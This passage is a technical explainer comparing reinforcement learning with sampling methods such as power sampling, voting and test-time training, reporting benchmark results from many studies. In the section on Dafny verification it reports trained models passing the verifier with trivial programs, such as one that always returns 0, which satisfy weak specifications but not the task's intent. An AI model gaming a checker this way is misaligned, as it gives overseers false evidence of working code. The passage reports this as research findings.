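| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
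| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On MATH500 it also kept the base model's coverage at large $k$, unlike GRPO. But the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so the programming results don't compare power sampling with reinforcement learning on programming. Phi gained almost nothing from GRPO even on mathematics, so the GRPO-trained Phi is a weak baseline. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute, produced more than three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

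Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier is $N T/4B$, where $N$ is the number of rewrites per block, $T$ the answer's length and $B$ the block size. With the same settings, it would be about 88 for answers ten times as long. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that cuts the delay more than tenfold.

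Later tests were less favourable to power sampling. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved three models by 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, while reinforcement learning improved them by about another 10 points. The gain from power sampling was probably smaller partly because their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent improvement, and the trained models scored 6 to 14 points higher. These problems need longer answers, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

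The same researchers found a difference between the trained model and its base model that sharpening doesn't reproduce. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone. When they kept that opening but used the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, as sharpening would, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's choices.

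Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the samplers reach the power distribution. A simple search that keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for a recent power sampler. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the distribution more closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1% to 78.4%, but the version without instruction tuning collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the most probable answers tend to be short. The less accurate samplers avoided this problem because they never got close to the power distribution.

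Power sampling can also make voting less accurate. If B's three solutions in the example all reach the correct answer and A's reaches a wrong one, the base model is right 60% of the time, and a vote over many samples is almost always right. Under the fourth power, the correct answer's share falls to 16% and the vote picks the wrong answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that voting over power samples instead of base samples lowered scores in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer before raising the totals to a power. As the power increases, the result approaches the majority answer.

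### Voting before and after training

Reinforcement learning can cause the same conflict. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 25% of the time, and many other answers the rest of the time. If training raises the correct answer to 35% and that wrong answer to 45%, a single sample is more likely to be correct, but a majority vote over many samples changes from right to wrong.

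Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, compared votes over 160 samples per problem before and after GRPO. They trained instruction-tuned models on 2,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five tests, with three runs per setting. The last column shows results for 16 adapters (small sets of added weights), each trained on a sixteenth of the problems and contributing 10 votes. Together, the 16 adapters used the same training budget as the single adapter in the previous column.

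| Model | Gain on one sample | Vote before training | Vote after training | Vote among 16 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

Voting still helped after training, raising the trained Llama model's average score from 38.9% on one sample to 51.5%. But the untrained model's vote scored higher, because its errors were less alike. The Llama vote had peaked at 58.5% a quarter of the way through training, so a developer who planned to vote would have done better to stop there. Some of these differences are uncertain, since the trained 3B model's vote varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. With only 16 votes, the trained and untrained models scored about the same on average.

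Training did better in an experiment by Hübotter and colleagues. After reinforcement learning on related problems with known answers, their version of Qwen3-8B scored higher with one sample than the starting model did with a vote over 64 samples, averaged across mathematics and science tests. Voting improved the trained model further. Its single-sample gains were as large as 29 points, which may have outweighed any loss of variety. However, the two methods did not use equal compute. Training used 32,000 samples for each test set, from two passes over 1,000 problems with 16 answers each. On a 30-problem AIME set, that many samples would have allowed more than 1,000 votes per problem, although extra votes would not have helped where the model's most common answer was wrong.

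Changing the training objective can make training and voting work better together. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) reports that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gain less than they could from voting and repeated attempts, and it adjusts the advantages to suit whichever method the developer plans to use. Training isn't the only cause of shared errors. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

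Extra computation can also go into one long attempt. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) compares two ways of using 256,000 tokens on an olympiad-style problem. One long chain of reasoning did significantly better than a vote among 16 chains of 16,000 tokens. This held for both a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version with further reinforcement learning. So a base model that does worse than a trained one under voting might do better if the same tokens were used differently.

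### What a tie would prove

If best-of-n with a perfect verifier scores the same as a trained model, the base model could already write enough correct solutions to account for the trained model's score, which supports the reweighting view. Training still isn't redundant, because the verifier uses the answers to the test questions, while the trained model learned from the answers to other questions. To get the same score, the trained model must have learned something general about which solutions are likely to be right.

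A tie between training and either voting or power sampling would be stronger evidence for that view, because neither sampling method uses correct answers, so the information in the reward wouldn't have been needed to reach that score. Karan and Du came close to such a tie on MATH500, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen many of those problems in pretraining, and memorised solutions tend to have a high probability. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since Phi improved too. Zhang and colleagues found nothing close to a tie on the harder AIME problems.

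A trained model that beats sampling more and choosing may not have a new ability, because the selector may have overlooked correct answers among the samples. In Yang, Zang and colleagues' experiments with factual questions, training beat voting by a wide margin, yet 256 samples from the starting model usually contained the facts the trained model recalled.

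## Whether such gains appear on real and unsolved problems

Experiments on string functions, letter puzzles and Manufactoria gave the clearest evidence that training can build new abilities, but researchers chose or designed those tasks to control what the model already knew. Reinforcement learning's best-known success on a problem people already cared about was in Go, where the rules determine the winner exactly.

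### What AlphaGo Zero had

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who would win. Before each move, a search guided by the network explored 1,600 continuations and returned a better set of move probabilities, $\pi_a$. Training then minimized

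$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the second trains it to prefer the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network made the next search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better targets.

AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the gap, taken literally, means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. Learning from wins and losses had therefore taken the network itself from random moves to roughly professional level.

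Unlike AlphaGo Zero, ordinary GRPO has no search that improves on the policy, so it can only reinforce answers that the policy has sampled. With a pass/fail reward, it also receives a single number for an answer of several thousand tokens, while AlphaGo Zero had a separate target for every move.

Self-play also kept the difficulty matched to the player's strength. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time, however strong it becomes, so the result of the game stays informative. A fixed set of problems, by contrast, gets easier as the model improves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 competition mathematics problems and tracked the share for which every sampled answer was correct. Such problems produce no update, and their share rose from almost zero to over 50% within 50 steps and settled at about 75%.

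### Making solved problems hard again

Xu and colleagues made such problems useful again by chaining them. In one example, the answer to the first problem is 7, and the second problem contains the constant 1. They combined the two by calling the first answer $X$, replacing the constant with $Y$, and defining $Y$ as 6 less than $X$. The model has to solve both parts, but the verifier checks only the final answer.

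These are the average single-attempt scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on four mathematics tests after different kinds of training:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original 12,000 | 16.6% |
| 12,000 chained pairs | 18.8% |
| About 199,000 chained pairs | 20.2% |
| Original problems, then pairs, then chains of three | 26.3% |
| 12,000 pairs placed side by side without a link | 12.4% |
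| 12,000 pairs with the first answer supplied | 16.4% |

The last two rows show that longer prompts alone don't help. The model benefited only when it had to work out the first answer and use it. Training in stages gave the best result, although some of that gain may have come from the extra training.

Xu and colleagues also took 7,200 problems that a partly trained model always solved. Sampling up to 32 answers to each, to look for mistakes to learn from, raised the model's average over six tests by 0.4 points, while chaining the same problems raised it by 2.7 points.

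Training on pairs also helped with longer chains. On chains of three problems, the 4B model scored 69.4% after training on pairs and 40.3% after training on the original problems. So the pattern that Yuan and colleagues found with string functions also appears with real mathematics. But these are all single-attempt scores, so they don't measure coverage.

### Longer training on ordinary benchmarks

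Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning needs more time to produce new abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with the current model. These resets let the model move further from its starting point, while the penalty still limited its drift between resets.

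Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, found the large-sample losses described earlier. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, where ProRL's second model gained 39 questions and lost 113. In mathematics, it gained 9 and lost 62. The next table compares the first ProRL model with its base model on individual puzzles, with one attempt and with the largest number of attempts the researchers tried.

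| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Planning how to move boxes | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Patterns in a row of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

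The graph puzzle shows that too few samples can hide an ability the base model already has. The base model solved none of the instances in one attempt and only 41% within 1,024 attempts, but 90% within 4,096. Box planning is a better candidate for a new ability, because ProRL's lead was wider after 16,384 attempts than after one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could often do the individual steps but rarely combined them into a complete solution. They also consider a simpler explanation, that training made the model use the required answer format more reliably.

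On more ordinary tests, the base model usually solved more questions than the trained model when both had many attempts. With 2,048 attempts per question, training lowered the share of questions solved from 46.4% to 43.0% on one version of LiveCodeBench, from 94.1% to 90.5% on a set of college science problems, and from 23.3% to 18.0% on short factual questions. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

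The researchers also measured how much probability each model assigned to solutions written by stronger models. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model had solved, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 8.8 under the base model to 14.9 under ProRL. Training had therefore made these solutions less likely, though the change may partly reflect a difference in writing style. On olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

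Without ProRL's safeguards, longer training did more harm. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model with DAPO and gave it 256 attempts at each question on an olympiad test. After 30 steps, the trained model solved 13 questions that the base model had not, but failed 22 that the base model had solved. After 300 steps, it solved only 5 new questions and failed 61 that the base model had solved.

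### Adding a few worked solutions

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a much clearer increase in coverage, but its method gives the model more than a reward. Each round of training has three stages:

1. Sample 256 answers to every training problem to find those that the model rarely or never solves.
2. Have a teacher model write solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and fine-tune the model on them.
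3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to include both difficult ones and some that the model can already solve.

The researchers ran three rounds of the curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The curriculum raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed 38 they had solved before, a difference too large to be due to chance.

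Like distillation and the solution openings in *POPE*, the solutions contain information that a pass/fail reward does not. A few dozen of them can apparently be enough for the model to occasionally earn a reward on some problems where it previously earned none, and GRPO can then reinforce those successes. But the paper compares the complete method only with the base model and ordinary RLVR, not with a model fine-tuned on the same solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much each stage contributed.

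Some of the base models also scored suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, whereas Zuo and colleagues measured an average of 26.9% for it with a single attempt. Something in the test setup, such as a length limit or a strict answer format, probably lowered its score, and training may have taught it to get around this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from a more plausible 49.8% on MATH500 in one attempt. Its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, gains of four and three problems.

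### An exact checker for the wrong statement

Grading against an answer key can reward bad reasoning, and unit tests cover only some inputs. Formal verification avoids both problems. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a specification of what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every possible input.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny tasks. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

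Tan read some of the programs and found them much less impressive than the reward suggested. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another task, the prompt already contained a function that computed the required area, and the model just called it. The verifier's proofs were valid in both cases, but they proved that the code met the specification, not that it did what the task's author wanted. Even an exact verifier can therefore have a high false positive rate when measured against the intended task.

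Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and removed those with poor or trivial specifications, leaving 1,149. On the new held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The cleaner tasks gave a more reliable reward, but the model earned it too rarely to learn much from it.

In a further experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. The thesis's abstract compares this with the earlier 9.7%, but that figure came from a much smaller model with one attempt per task. The model seems to have learned little about repairing programs from the error messages, because 87 of the 90 successes that Tan logged on held-out tasks came on the first attempt.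 Some of the improvement was in format. At the start, about 70% of the held-out attempts failed because the model didn't put its code in the required structure, and by the end only 1–2% failed for that reason.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing verified programs in one or a few attempts, but not that the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't solve given many attempts.

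### Training on one problem at a time

A model can train on a particular problem while trying to solve it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the language Lean, used this approach at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A program checks every step of a Lean proof, so a lucky final answer is not rewarded. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), AlphaProof had a language model generate easier problems related to the target problem, then used reinforcement learning on them.

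AlphaProof solved three of the six olympiad problems. Together with a fourth solution from a separate geometry system, this earned a silver-medal score. Training on easier variants of a problem gave the model successes to learn from when it couldn't yet solve the original, as related tasks did with Manufactoria. But the medal score alone doesn't show how much this extra training added to what a longer search with the unchanged model would have found.

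Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method, TTT-Discover, with repeated sampling from an unchanged model. The method is for problems where solutions have a score, such as the running time of a program, and only the best solution matters. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 512 answers per step. They also drew the same total number of answers, 25,600, independently from the unchanged model and kept the best. A typical run cost about $500.

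One of their problems, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is how to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size. Each whole number $k$ has a count, which is the number of pairs, one number from each set, that differ by $k$. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. A proposed construction gives an upper limit on the best achievable value, and a short program can check that limit. The table shows this and some of their other results.

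| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| An inequality about functions (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Program for an H100 graphics chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
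| Programming contest on scheduling (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first two results also beat the best earlier AI results. But on a second inequality, the method reached 0.959, short of the record of 0.961, and on another chip-programming task its programs were no faster than the best human one.

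### How much of the gain comes from training

TTT-Discover both trains the model and lets new attempts start from earlier solutions instead of from scratch. It picks those solutions using a rule, adapted from AlphaGo's search, that favours ones that have led to high scores and ones the model has rarely tried to improve.

The training objective is also unusual. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but here a single outstanding solution is worth more than many good ones. The method therefore maximizes

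$$\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best answers. Leaving out a KL term, an answer's advantage is $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the group's average of $e^{\beta R}$, minus 1. Take four invented answers with rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and let $\beta$ be 20:

| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under this objective |
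|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.72 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.49 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | +0.49 | −0.57 |
| 1 | +0.74 | +2.15 |

GRPO reinforces all three good answers, while the new objective reinforces only the best one. The researchers adjust $\beta$ for each starting solution to keep training stable.

Each component was tested on the H100 task. The figures are the running times, in microseconds, of the best program found in each setting. Every setting used the same number of samples.

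| Training | Every attempt starts from nothing | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| To raise the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| To find the best solution | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training without reuse barely improved on best-of-25,600, while reuse alone accounted for almost 80% of the total improvement. Only the combination beat the best human program. The training objective also mattered, since training for the average reward added little to reuse. These are single results, so luck could explain the small differences, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from 2,061 to 1,203.

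The comparison with 25,600 independent samples therefore exaggerates the effect of training. A fairer baseline is an unchanged model that can build on its earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran one such system, OpenEvolve, with the same model and number of samples. It scored 0.70 on the cell data in the table, almost as high as TTT-Discover's 0.71. It did clearly worse on the mathematics problems, but its prompts grew so long that many answers reached the length limit unfinished.

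Equal numbers of samples also don't mean equal computation, because updating the model takes extra computation. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) raises this objection. In its smaller experiments on generating code, which used 320 samples in total, one or two updates worked best and further training made the results worse. That study aimed to use a limited budget well, while TTT-Discover looked for a single record. *CURIO* (2026), a later method that adds a reward for unexpected outcomes, treats search and training as complementary, which fits the results on the H100 task.

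The reward also determines what a record means. In the mathematics problems, anyone can check that a construction gives the stated limit. The chip program passed its correctness checks, but the competition's organizers warned that its lower-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. They said it used a similar strategy to the best human programs but executed it better. A biologist who reviewed the method for cell data noted that a better score may not lead to better biological insights.

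### What a discovery leaves open

A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has published. Tan cites Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that proved open Erdős problems in Lean, including numbers 728 and 1026. Such proofs show that AI systems can produce answers beyond those in their training data, and because Lean checks every step, the proofs' correctness doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

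But an answer can be new to mathematics and still be within the base model's reach. Before TTT-Discover, the best upper bound for Erdős' overlap problem was 0.380924, from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that prompts unchanged language models to improve earlier solutions. The table of TTT-Discover results shows that gpt-oss-120b lowered the bound to 0.380906 with 25,600 independent samples and no training on the problem. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, so sampling alone achieved more than a third of the total improvement over AlphaEvolve.

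The result with the unchanged gpt-oss-120b shows only that the additional training was not necessary for a new record. It doesn't show what a purely pretrained model could do, because gpt-oss-120b had already been through reinforcement learning at OpenAI. To measure what that earlier training contributed, researchers would need a copy of the model saved before it began.

The same uncertainty applies to any proof from a laboratory's internal model. Unless the laboratory publishes how the base model performs with the same search and number of attempts, outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the solution possible or only easier to find. If the training method is also secret, they can't tell how much the model learned from rewards and how much from worked proofs or hints. For a problem with an exact checker, the laboratory could answer much of this by running the base model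 on it and reporting how many attempts failed.
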